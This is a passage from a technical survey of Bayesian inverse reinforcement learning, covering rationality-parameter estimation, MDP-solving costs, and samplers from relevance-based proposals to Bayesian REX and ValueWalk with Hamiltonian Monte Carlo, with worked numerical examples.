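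Under the true reward, an optimal choice among k options has a probability of at least 1/k at every β. Underestimating β therefore wastes information from good choices, while overestimating it can make a single bad choice strong evidence against the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. A fitted β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme rewards. Regret was scaled so that the optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. For people with both biases, it was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. A fitted β did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. No single β can describe such people well, because the best-fitting value changes with the reward they are pursuing.

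In a small user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately difficult, because participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second and the piece kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the data from the other four, which gave 35 trials.

The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five of the 35 trials, so the p-values are probably too small if the test treated the trials as independent.

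### Separate values for different choices

Jeon and colleagues allow a different β for each kind of feedback an observer combines. In their experiments on which kind to request, though, they treated every response as perfectly rational. Demonstrations were the most informative at first, but comparisons later became better for refining the estimate.

Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β. Even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when β is low. A noisy demonstrator chooses among many paths and often picks one that reveals little about the reward, whereas for a comparison the observer can select two paths that will be informative to compare.

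Other work divides β further. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one softmax for a demonstrator's choice of plan and another for how well the demonstrator carries it out, so a clumsy movement need not count as evidence of a poor plan. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons of language-model outputs, lowering it where people's judgements are likely to be unreliable. This resembles the separate β for each action in the sparse-noise model, except that the expected reliability of the feedback determines the value.

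*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person. It first uses the person's comparisons to estimate the product of β and their cost parameters, then estimates β by maximum likelihood and divides the product by it. Estimating β requires some information about scale, because comparisons that depend only on the product cannot determine β. Overestimating β by 10% makes all of the person's estimated cost parameters about 9% too small.

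β may also change while the observer is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models an agent whose estimates of the reward or of the Q-values improve over time, and points out that a softmax with a fixed β describes neither learning nor exploration. Suppose that in the two-state example with rewards (0, 1), an agent's β is 0.5 for its first 50 choices and 5 for the next 50. It chooses B about 61% of the time in the first half and 99% in the second. With the rewards known, a single β fitted to all 100 choices would be about 1.5. An observer using this value would expect the agent to choose A about once in every five later choices, when it actually does so about once in 90.

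## 2012 to 2023: fewer and cheaper MDP solutions

A sampler has to solve an MDP for every reward it proposes, so its running time is roughly the number of proposals multiplied by the time it takes to solve one MDP. From 2012 onwards, researchers tried to reduce either factor or to replace the likelihood with one that doesn't need Q*.

### What one proposal costs

Each round of policy iteration evaluates a policy by solving N linear equations, one for each state. This takes about N³/3 multiplications, and comparing the k actions in every state takes another kN². Brown and colleagues also cite cubic growth for evaluating a single policy.

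Value iteration avoids the linear equations. It starts from a guess at V* and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

One sweep over all states takes kN² multiplications, or kNd if each action can lead to only d states. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing the error by a factor of F takes at most log F / log(1/γ) sweeps.

As an example, take a grid of 400 squares with nine actions and γ = 0.99, the size Michini used to compare IRL algorithms. Dividing the error by 1,000 takes 688 sweeps. If policy iteration needs five rounds, the numbers of multiplications are:

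| Method | One round or sweep | One proposal | 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | 23 million | 114 million | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Value iteration, any transitions | 1.4 million | 990 million | 9.9 × 10¹² |
| Value iteration, three next squares per action | 10,800 | 7.4 million | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |

At ten billion multiplications per second, these totals take about 2 minutes, 17 minutes and 7 seconds, so efficient code can handle a few hundred states. In Michini's unoptimised Matlab code, the original Bayesian algorithm took 3.27 seconds per iteration on this grid, so 10,000 iterations would have taken nine hours. Larger problems are hard even for efficient code. With 10,000 states, policy iteration would take 19 days by the same calculation, and a chain with more rewards to infer also needs more steps.

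A warm start reduces the computation for each proposal by starting from the solution for the current reward. Changing one state's reward by δ changes each optimal value by at most δ/(1 − γ), whereas a starting guess of zero can be wrong by Rmax/(1 − γ). If δ is a hundredth of Rmax, the warm start's maximum initial error is 100 times smaller, and value iteration needs 230 sweeps instead of 688. Policy iteration often needs only one round. PolicyWalk's stored policy and Choi and Kim's cache of solved policies reduce computation in a similar way.

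### Proposing changes near the demonstrations

How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to reduce the number of proposals. When the original sampler proposes a new reward for a state far from the demonstrations, it solves an MDP and then almost always accepts the proposal, because the change makes little difference. How and Michini therefore concentrated proposals on states similar to those the expert visited.

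Michini's thesis gives the details. The sampler picks a state s at random, keeps it with probability ρ(s), and otherwise picks again. The relevance ρ(s) adds up the similarity of s to the states in the demonstration:

ρ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_s′ exp(−‖s − s′‖² / (2σ²))

where Z makes the highest relevance equal to 1. Once the sampler has kept a state, it raises or lowers that state's reward and solves the MDP from a warm start. A cooling schedule also raises the posterior ratio in the acceptance rule to a growing power, which makes the walk less willing to accept a less probable reward.

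Michini tested this in Room World, the five-room grid of 225 squares. The expert gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, all starting from the same square. The policy loss, averaged over ten runs, was the number of these 5,000 actions that differed from those of the optimal policy for the current sampled reward.

The original sampler's loss levelled off at about 500 after roughly 600 iterations. Cooling alone reached the same loss about three times as fast. Cooling and relevance together were about ten times as fast as the original and halved the final loss. That loss is close to the best possible, because the simulated expert chose at random 5% of the time and even the true reward would leave about 190 mismatches.

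The gain in speed is clear, but the loss curves do not show that any sampler explored the posterior, because a policy can start to match the expert long before the samples represent the uncertainty about the rewards. In 600 iterations, the original sampler proposes a change to each of the 225 rewards fewer than three times on average.

Cooling also changes the distribution that the walk samples. If a proposed reward is half as probable as the current one, an ordinary sampler accepts it 50% of the time. At Michini's starting power of 25, the walk accepts such a proposal about once in 34 million tries. The walk is then a search for a nearby peak, so Michini's algorithm returns a single reward function.

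The relevance rule does not have this problem in principle. The sampler is as likely to pick a given state for a step up as for the step back down, so the proposal remains symmetric and the long-run distribution is still the posterior. In practice, some states are never picked. Michini compared a narrow kernel (σ = 0.1) with a wide one (σ = 1). Before scaling, a visited square adds 0.61 to its neighbour's relevance with the wide kernel but only 2 × 10⁻²² with the narrow one, so the narrow kernel limits the inference almost entirely to visited squares.

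The other squares keep their initial reward, which the algorithm sets to the peak of the prior. In Room World that peak is at zero, the true reward of most squares, so the test favoured this choice. Keeping these rewards fixed also makes the result look most certain where the demonstrations contain the least information. If these rewards have no effect on the likelihood and the prior treats states as independent, the program could draw them from the prior without solving any MDP.

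But squares the expert never entered can still matter. If the expert walks around a square, a penalty there may best explain the detour, and a sampler that never changes that square's reward can't find the penalty. This may be one reason the narrow kernel converged faster than the wide one but to a higher loss.

### Sampling values with hidden scores

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, removed the MDP solver from the loop altogether. They sampled the optimal value function V* and obtained the reward from it:

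R(s) = V*(s) − γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

In the two-state example, V*(A) = 9 and V*(B) = 10 give a = 9 − 9 = 0 and b = 10 − 9 = 1. Finding V* from the reward takes many sweeps, but finding the reward from V* takes only one. (Samplers from 2024 apply the same idea to Q-values.)

Singh and colleagues also replaced the softmax. In their model, the agent gives each action a score,

u(a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) + ε(a)

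and takes the action with the highest score. The noise terms ε(a) are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. They can represent mistakes in carrying out an optimal policy. They can also represent small extra rewards that only the agent sees, in which case the agent makes no mistakes.

With V* = (9, 10), an agent in A moves with probability 0.76 under normal noise, close to the 0.71 under the softmax at β = 1. The models differ more for large mistakes. When the expected values of two actions differ by 9, the agent picks the worse one about once in 8,000 choices under the softmax at β = 1 and about once in 10 billion under normal noise. One inexplicable action therefore affects the inference even more under normal noise than under the softmax.

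The likelihood of an observed action is the probability that its score exceeds all the others, which is an integral with no simple formula. Singh and colleagues avoided computing it by data augmentation, which adds the unobserved scores to the list of unknowns. Their sampler alternates between two steps:

1. Given the values, draw scores for every observation such that the action the agent took has the highest one.
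2. Given the scores, draw new values. The scores are linear in the values with normal noise, so this is an ordinary Bayesian regression, and the program can draw from the exact distribution.

With independent noise, the integral reduces to one dimension, so a program could also compute it numerically. Augmentation has the advantage that its second step draws all the values together, without rejecting any draws.

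#### What parameter expansion changes

Plain augmentation can be extremely slow, because new values stay close to the current scores and vice versa. Suppose the agent in the two-state example chooses B in all 100 observations. The data are then evidence that V(B) − V(A) is large but set almost no upper limit on it. The sampler draws the next difference within about 0.14 of the average difference in the current scores, then draws new scores around it. A random walk with steps this small would take about 125,000 passes to move the difference from 50 to 100. Singh and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 50 for each value, so differences of this size are plausible.

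Parameter expansion adds a move to each pass, in which the sampler divides all the scores by one random factor and subtracts one random amount from all of them. This doesn't change which action has the highest score, so the new scores still fit every observed action. The sampler draws the factor and the amount jointly with the new values, so that the posterior stays unchanged. In the example, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 5%, which changes a difference of 50 by 2.5 instead of 0.14. Doubling the difference then takes about 200 passes.

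Singh and colleagues showed the effect on simulated data with seven states and three actions. From 50 observations, the sampler with parameter expansion estimated the posterior mean of one state's value as −8.4. Versions that only rescaled or only shifted the scores gave nearly the same estimate. Plain augmentation gave −3.56 and was still drifting, although it had started much closer to the answer. Shifting helped more than rescaling in this test. The sampler still needed long runs. Singh and colleagues drew 1.5 million samples and discarded half.

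#### Learning from a Tetris player

The main application was Tetris, where a player rotates and moves falling blocks to fill rows of a board. The board has too many possible positions to give each its own value, so Singh and colleagues wrote the value of a position as a weighted sum of three features: the height of the highest occupied square, the number of empty squares with an occupied one above them, and the unevenness of the surface.

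They first used simulated players with known weights. For the best of these players, they inferred the weights from 100 moves and had a program choose the moves that the posterior predicted most often. The simulated player's own game lasted all 500 recorded moves. The program lasted 250 moves in 80 of 100 trials, so it played similarly but not as well.

A person then played 500 moves. Singh and colleagues used the posterior from at most the first 100 to predict the last 400, and they judged that three features could capture significant information about the player's policy.

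In a third experiment, a person saw the same 100 blocks under time limits of 10, 5, 3 and 1 seconds per move. The player made 100, 72, 55 and 17 moves in time, and the posterior was narrower with longer limits. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the additional data. But players in a hurry probably also choose less carefully. The model fixes the size of the noise, so it can represent carelessness only as weaker preferences. This ambiguity, which is the same as the one between β and the scale of the reward, could explain part of the difference between the posteriors.

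The sampler avoids solving MDPs, but it needs a prior on values instead of rewards. Singh and colleagues used independent normal distributions for the values and then shifted the values to sum to zero. In the two-state example, this turns the values (9, 10) into (−0.5, 0.5), which correspond to the rewards (−0.95, 0.05). These rewards produce the same behaviour as (0, 1), but under this prior the two rewards can never both be positive. An observer who expects most rewards to be zero would find it hard to express that belief as a simple prior on V*. In Tetris, the aim was to imitate the player in the same game, so the reward mattered less.

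### Inferring a few feature weights

Many later samplers keep the softmax over Q* but infer only a few feature weights, as Trinh and colleagues did with four weights for 25 squares. Their sampler perturbs the weights at random, then rescales them to length one. It also tunes the size of the perturbations towards a target acceptance rate, so the analyst doesn't have to find a good size by trial and error. The adjustments shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, which matters because a sampler that keeps adapting to its own past may not converge to the posterior.

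Sampling weights reduces the number of steps because each proposal can change all four weights, and through them the rewards of all 25 squares. Each proposal still requires solving the full MDP. Trinh and colleagues wanted to know when a robot had seen enough demonstrations, so they ran the sampler again after each new one. They also solved another MDP for every reward they sampled, to measure how much value the robot's policy would lose under that reward. They list the time and resources needed for repeated MCMC as a limitation of their experiments.

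The features must also describe what the expert cares about. If A and B in the two-state example had the same features, every choice of weights would give a = b, and the model would predict random behaviour however consistently the agent chose B. With a few hand-written features, the posterior over the weights can be very narrow even when the resulting reward function is wrong.

### Ranking trajectories instead of explaining actions

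Brown and Niekum considered two ways to make Bayesian IRL work for tasks with visual input, such as Atari games: approximate Q* quickly or change the likelihood. Training an agent to play one game could take hours or days, so they chose a new likelihood. Someone ranks pairs of demonstrations, and the observer infers a reward that explains the rankings. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

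Pr(j above i | R) = exp(β R(j)) / [exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))]

where R(i) is the total reward along trajectory i. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It has the same form as the softmax over actions, but the only alternatives are two recorded trajectories. The observer therefore doesn't need to know what the best continuation would have been, or even the transition probabilities.

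The likelihood takes especially little computation when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The total reward of a trajectory is then the weight vector multiplied by the trajectory's total features, which the program computes only once. Brown and colleagues, who called the method Bayesian REX in 2020, used 12 demonstrations and 64 features. Each proposal then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications for the trajectory totals, so 100,000 proposals take about 77 million, fewer than policy iteration needs for a single proposal on the 400-square grid.

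The 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimated that one sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours, because it would require training a game-playing agent for the proposed reward. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

Rankings of trajectories with different lengths can also reveal the level of the rewards, which actions never do under the softmax over Q*. In the two-state example, A, B, B earns a + 2b and A, A, B earns 2a + b, so their ranking depends only on b − a. But B, B, B, B earns 2b more than B, B, so their ranking depends on b itself. This information can be misleading if better players just survive longer, because the sampler may then infer a reward for survival.

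Brown and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on random grids small enough to solve:

- When both methods received ranked, suboptimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX always did significantly better. This was true even against a version of Bayesian IRL that could learn from demonstrations labelled good or bad.
- When both received more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, Bayesian IRL did significantly better. Bayesian REX had to generate its own comparisons by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour.

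The second result shows that the method loses information by using only trajectory totals. Each action of a near-optimal expert is evidence against the other actions available in that state, but a comparison with random behaviour shows only that the whole trajectory is better than chance.

The speed also depends on keeping the features fixed. Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to produce them, partly on the rankings that the sampler later used, and then sampled only the weights of its last layer. The posterior therefore leaves out uncertainty about the features.

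Treating the rankings as independent evidence can also make the posterior too narrow. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies 66 probabilities as if each comparison were a new judgement. If the labels come from a single ordering, however, many of them follow from the others. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 items, so an ordering contains no more information than 29 yes-or-no answers.

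### Solving the MDPs in advance

If the possible rewards come from a short list, a program can solve the MDP for each one before sampling begins. Michini divided a demonstration into parts and explained each part by a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward. Only states the demonstrator visited could be subgoals, which kept the list short. Using the stored Q-values, the sampler repeatedly reassigned each observed action to a subgoal and chose a new subgoal for each group of actions. The method did not require knowing the number of subgoals beforehand.

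On the 400-square grid, five demonstrations of 15 steps each required at most 75 MDP solutions, however long the chain ran. Preparing them took 15.3 seconds, and each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 for the original Bayesian algorithm. Including preparation, the policy loss levelled off after 17.4 seconds, compared with 344 for the original algorithm, and both methods reached the same loss.

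Subgoals can also explain behaviour that no single reward function on states can explain. In another test, the demonstrator visited three places in turn and then returned to its starting point. Michini's sampler found all four subgoals, while the three methods that looked for one reward function did not converge. But a list of subgoals does not describe how the demonstrator weighs one goal against another, and a positive reward at a single state cannot represent something the demonstrator wants to avoid. The method also stops saving time when demonstrations cover most of a large environment, because every new state adds another MDP to solve.

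Solving even one MDP was infeasible for a small quadrotor, because discretizing its positions and speeds would give more than 10¹⁰ states. Michini replaced Q* with a simple controller that steers straight towards a subgoal, and made an observed action more probable the closer it was to the controller's action. This works only where the controller reasonably approximates how the demonstrator would move.

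Mandyam and colleagues wanted to keep a posterior over general reward functions without computing Q* during sampling. An early version of their work from 2022, *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented the cost of solving an MDP at every iteration as the reason for a new likelihood. They start from m observations (s_j, a_j, R_j) of experts whose rewards are known, and estimate the probability of a state-action pair under a new reward R as

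p(s, a | R) = Σ_j K((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) K′(R, R_j) / Σ_j K′(R, R_j)

K and K′ are kernels whose values shrink with distance. In a simulation, the analyst has to solve one MDP for each training reward to produce the expert's behaviour, but the sampler solves none.

This formula estimates how often an agent is in state s and takes action a, whereas the softmax gives the probability of the action once the agent is in s. The states an expert visits are therefore also evidence about the reward. However, if the new expert starts in a different place from the training experts, the method can wrongly infer a difference in reward from the difference in starting points.

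The estimate is also poor outside the range of the training rewards. Suppose a = 0 in the two-state example and the observer has data from two agents. One has b = 1 and moves out of A 71% of the time, and the other has b = −1 and does so 29% of the time. For a candidate reward of b = 3, nearly all the weight goes to the agent with b = 1, so the estimate is about 71%, whereas the softmax with β = 1 gives 94%. No candidate reward can raise the estimate above 71%, the rate for the agent that moved most often.

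The number of training rewards imposes a more serious limit. Mandyam and colleagues use Gaussian kernels, so K′(R, R_j) is proportional to exp(−‖R − R_j‖²/(2h)), where h sets the kernel's width. Expanding the square produces a ‖R‖² term, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The likelihood then depends on R only through the differences between its inner products with the training rewards. With q training rewards, the observer can therefore learn about at most q − 1 combinations of the unknown rewards from the likelihood.

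In Mandyam and colleagues' smallest test, a grid of four squares, the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). With these, the formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of the first two squares. Under the uniform prior they used, the posterior for the other two squares should be the same as the prior. But they report samples concentrated around the true reward, (0, 0, 0, 1), so the experiment may have used something that the printed formula leaves out.

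On a grid of 25 squares with three training rewards, the posterior mean led an agent to the goal but was wrong in some other squares. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of kernel estimation in many dimensions and recommend inferring feature weights instead. As counted above, three training rewards can constrain at most two of the 25 dimensions, which is a simpler reason to expect errors.

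The strongest evidence comes from a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, and the data included four training tasks, just enough to constrain three weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new expert, the method lost less value than AVRIL or about the same amount. AVRIL fits a simple approximation to the posterior instead of sampling from it, and giving it a prior based on the training rewards did not reliably eliminate the difference.

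Mandyam and colleagues also proved that, as the data grow, their posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the expert's behaviour. The proof requires the training rewards to cover the whole space of possible rewards. With ten values per weight, that would take 1,000 training tasks for three weights and ten billion for ten, so for more than a few weights this coverage could require more MDP solutions than an ordinary sampler.

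## 2024: sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk and most of its successors propose a reward and then solve an MDP to compute how probable the observed actions are under it. ValueWalk, a sampler introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, instead proposes the optimal Q-values and then computes the corresponding reward. Singh and colleagues had sampled state values in 2012, but they replaced the softmax with normal noise and put their prior on the values. ValueWalk keeps the softmax over Q* and the prior on rewards, so it targets the same posterior as a correctly normalised PolicyWalk.

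### From Q-values to rewards

If rewards may depend on the action, the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values can be rearranged to give the reward:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Computing R from Q* takes about as long as one sweep of value iteration, because every term on the right-hand side is known. Finding Q* from R requires planning, since Q* appears twice in the equation, once inside a maximum.

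The sampler can also propose any Q-values. The Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward, so the proposed values are always the Q* of the reward computed from them.

Here is the calculation for two proposals in the two-state example, where γ = 0.9. The second proposal differs from the first only in the value of moving out of A.

| State and action | First Q | First reward | Second Q | Second reward |
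|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9.2 = −0.18 |
| A, move | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.2 |
| B, stay | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| B, move | 9.1 | 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 − 0.9 × 9.2 = 0.82 |

The first proposal yields the familiar rewards, 0 in A and 1 in B. The second is the Q* of a reward function that assigns −0.18 to staying in A and 0.2 to leaving it.

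### Rewards on states only

If the reward depends only on the state, the second proposal is inadmissible, and so is almost every other list of four Q-values. The admissible ones form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and a random proposal would practically never land on it. Bajgar and colleagues therefore sample one value per state in this case. The reward follows from these values as it did for Singh and colleagues: it is V*(s) minus γ times the highest average value of the next state. The likelihood also needs the Q-values, for which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula:

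Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

The number of sampled values has to match the number of unknown rewards, which is a restriction when states share rewards. In a grid of 36 squares with three unknown terrain types, the 36 values must lie in a three-dimensional set. That is probably why *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used PolicyWalk for its grid with terrain types and ValueWalk for the grids where every square had its own reward.

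### One step of the sampler

For a finite MDP with known transitions, a step of ValueWalk goes as follows:

1. Propose a vector of Q-values.
2. Find the best action in each state under these values, and compute the reward R from the rearranged Bellman equation.
3. Evaluate the reward prior at R, and multiply it by a determinant that corrects for the change from rewards to Q-values.
4. Compute the softmax probability of each observed action directly from the proposed Q-values.
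5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, compare the product with that of the current sample, and accept or reject Q and R together.

For example, suppose the rewards depend only on the state and have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let β = 1, and suppose the observer has seen the agent move from A to B once. The walk is at V = (9, 10), so the rewards are (0, 1), and it proposes V = (9.2, 10). The new rewards are a = 9.2 − 9 = 0.2 and b = 10 − 9 = 1. The gap between moving and staying in A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability of the observed move falls from 0.711 to 0.673. The prior density falls by a factor of 0.980, and the determinant stays the same here. The walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.980 × 0.673/0.711 = 0.93, and none of these calculations required planning.

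Bajgar and colleagues prove that if the chain of Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the chain of rewards it produces. Q-vectors and rewards correspond one to one, so the reward chain is the Q-value chain after a change of variables.

### The determinant

The determinant corrects for the stretching of the space, the same effect that moved the MAP reward when b became tanh(u). As long as the best action in each state stays the same, the reward is a linear function of the Q-values:

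R = (I − γP̄)Q

The entry of P̄ for two state-action pairs (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, if a′ is the best action in s′, and zero otherwise. The matrix I − γP̄ turns a small box of Q-values with volume v into a set of rewards with volume v × det(I − γP̄). The box and its image must contain the same probability, which gives

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) × det(I − γP̄)

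The determinant is always positive. It is the product of 1 − γλ over the eigenvalues λ of P̄. Each row of P̄ consists of probabilities that sum to one, so no λ has an absolute value above 1. A real λ therefore contributes a factor of at least 1 − γ, which is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes |1 − γλ|², which is also positive.

P̄ has Nk rows, but if π is the best policy under Q, then det(I − γP̄) = det(I − γT^π), where T^π has only N rows. The determinant changes only when the best policy changes, so a program can store it between steps.

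Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant did not significantly change their samples. In the two-state example it makes no difference. The best policy is always to move to the better state and stay there, so the determinant is 1 − γ = 0.1 at every point in the walk and cancels from every ratio.

The determinant does not cancel in every problem. With deterministic moves, an agent that follows a fixed policy ends up either in a terminal state or in a loop. A loop of L states contributes a factor of 1 − γ^L, and states outside the loops contribute 1. If the best policy settles in either of two corners of a grid, depending on the starting point, there are two loops of length one, and the determinant is 0.01 when γ = 0.9. Omitting the determinant amounts to dividing the reward prior by it, which makes rewards that produce two resting places ten times as probable relative to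 those that produce one. In a small grid where the expert heads for a terminal goal, most plausible rewards lead to the same destination, so the determinant hardly varies. The omission may matter more when the data do not determine how many places the expert would settle in.

### Replacing the maximum

The maximum in the Bellman equation has kinks where the best action changes. Bajgar and colleagues smoothed it by averaging over the next actions with softmax weights, using a separate inverse temperature. A low inverse temperature distorts the computed reward. With Q-values of 10 and 9.1 in state B and an inverse temperature of 1, the average is 9.74 instead of 10, and the computed reward for staying in B is 1.23 instead of 1. With an inverse temperature of 10, the error in the reward is 0.0001. The determinant also becomes approximate, because the weights change with Q.

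Soft Q-values avoid both errors. Their equation contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is already smooth, and it can be rearranged for the reward in the same way. The derivative of that logarithm is exactly the agent's softmax policy, so using this policy instead of the best one in I − γP̄ would give the exact determinant. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) describes earlier imitation learning methods that used the reward implied by soft Q-values.

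### Using the gradient

Every quantity in ValueWalk is now an explicit formula in the Q-values or state values, and a program can differentiate it automatically. In the example above, as long as V(B) > V(A), the rewards are a = V(A) − 0.9V(B) and b = 0.1V(B). Up to a constant, the log posterior is

−a²/2 − b²/2 − log(1 + exp(−0.9(V(B) − V(A))))

At V = (9, 10) its slope is −0.26 with respect to V(A) and 0.16 with respect to V(B), so the posterior rises as the two values move apart.

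Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses these slopes by treating the current sample as a ball on a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior:

1. Give the ball a random momentum ρ, drawn from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate.
2. Let it roll for a number of small steps. In each one, the gradient changes the momentum by half a step, the momentum moves the ball by a full step, and the gradient at the new position changes the momentum by another half step.
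3. Compare the total energy H = −log Pr(Q | O) + ½‖ρ‖² at the two ends of the path, and accept the end point with probability exp(H_start − H_end), capped at 1.

If the steps were infinitely small, the energy would stay constant and the sampler would accept every proposal. It still accepts most proposals when the steps are small but finite, even if the ball has rolled a long way.

The ball barely moves if the path is too short, and may roll back to where it began if the path is too long. The no-U-turn rule sets the length automatically by doubling the path, forwards or backwards at random, until its two ends start to approach each other. It then picks a point from the path.

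A path of 50 small steps needs about 50 gradients. In ValueWalk, each gradient takes one application of the Bellman equation. Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC, where each gradient requires the optimal policy for a new reward. The program treats this policy as fixed when differentiating, because a tiny change in the reward almost never alters it.

Working with values also has a drawback, because the plausible values form a long, narrow ridge. In the two-state example, adding 1 to both values changes each reward by only 0.1, whereas adding 1 to V(A) alone changes a by 1. The ratio between these changes is 10, and at γ = 0.99 it would be 100. The step size must be small enough for the narrow direction, so a path needs many steps to travel along the ridge. A random walk that changed one value at a time would do much worse.

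The posterior can still have separate peaks after the change from rewards to Q-values. The logarithm of the softmax is concave in the Q-values, so the likelihood alone no longer produces several peaks, but the prior now depends on a maximum over Q-values and can produce them. HMC rarely crosses deep valleys between peaks. If the density in a valley is 22,000 times lower than at the peak, the ball needs a push of about 4.5 standard deviations in the right direction, which happens about once in 260,000 draws.

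### The gridworld test

Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers on their nine-state grid, using 50 observed steps. ValueWalk and PolicyWalk with HMC each drew 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. A standard diagnostic compares variation between chains with variation within them, and a value of 1 means no sign of poor mixing. It was at most 1.01 for every reward. The original PolicyWalk drew a million samples.

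A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference between ValueWalk's and PolicyWalk's samples for any of the nine rewards (all p-values above 0.2). With 1,000 independent samples, the test detects gaps of about four percentage points. This is a reasonable check of each reward's distribution, but it doesn't cover correlations between rewards, and it was run on only one small problem.

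They then measured the computing time per effective sample on three sizes of grid:

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

On the largest grid, with 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days, PolicyWalk with HMC about five hours, and ValueWalk 13 minutes. HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, HMC hardly helped, and almost all of the speedup came from avoiding planning.

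ValueWalk's time barely rose between 36 and 144 states, although each step involves more arithmetic on a larger grid. A fifth of a second is also a long time for a problem with nine unknowns. Software overhead and long HMC paths probably take up most of the time at these sizes, so the time is unlikely to stay nearly flat on much larger grids. In the later active-learning experiments of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 100 warm-up steps and 1,000 samples on a grid of 100 squares took about five minutes on one processor thread, or 0.27 seconds per step, without adjusting for correlation between samples.

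### A goal that may be unpleasant

The terminal goal in Bajgar and colleagues' grid could have a mildly negative reward if other rewards were negative too. For example, an agent might receive reward a for each step it spends in a single state, and reward g once if it leaves for a terminal state, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10a and leaving is worth a + 0.9g, so leaving is better whenever g > 10a, which can hold for a negative g if a is also negative.

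If a = 0, the agent prefers to leave only if g is positive. If a = −1, it prefers to leave whenever g is above −10, so a goal with a reward of −3 is still worth reaching.

The obstacle's reward was also clearer relative to other rewards than by itself. The expert had walked around the obstacle, and nearly all samples gave it a lower reward than the two squares below it. This appears as a sharp edge in a plot of pairs of rewards, but is not visible in the nine separate histograms.

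### Continuous states

When the state consists of continuous measurements, such as the angle and speed of a pole, there are too many states to give each its own Q-value. ValueWalk then samples the parameters θ of a function Q_θ(s, a), usually a small neural network. The likelihood is the same softmax, computed from the network's outputs. The prior is a Gaussian process, and the program evaluates it only at a chosen set of state-action pairs, where it computes

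R(s, a) = Q_θ(s, a) − γ × the average of max_a′ Q_θ(s′, a′) over sampled next states s′

The next states can come from a simulator or a model of the environment. If the observer has only the recorded demonstrations, each average uses just the one next state that followed.

A single next state is enough to compute the reward if the environment is deterministic, but otherwise the result depends on which next state happened to occur. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or one worth −10. Its true reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, the program computes a reward of −9 after the good outcome and 9 after the bad one. Both are extremely improbable under a prior with standard deviation 1, so the sampler will tend to draw networks that give the two states similar values.

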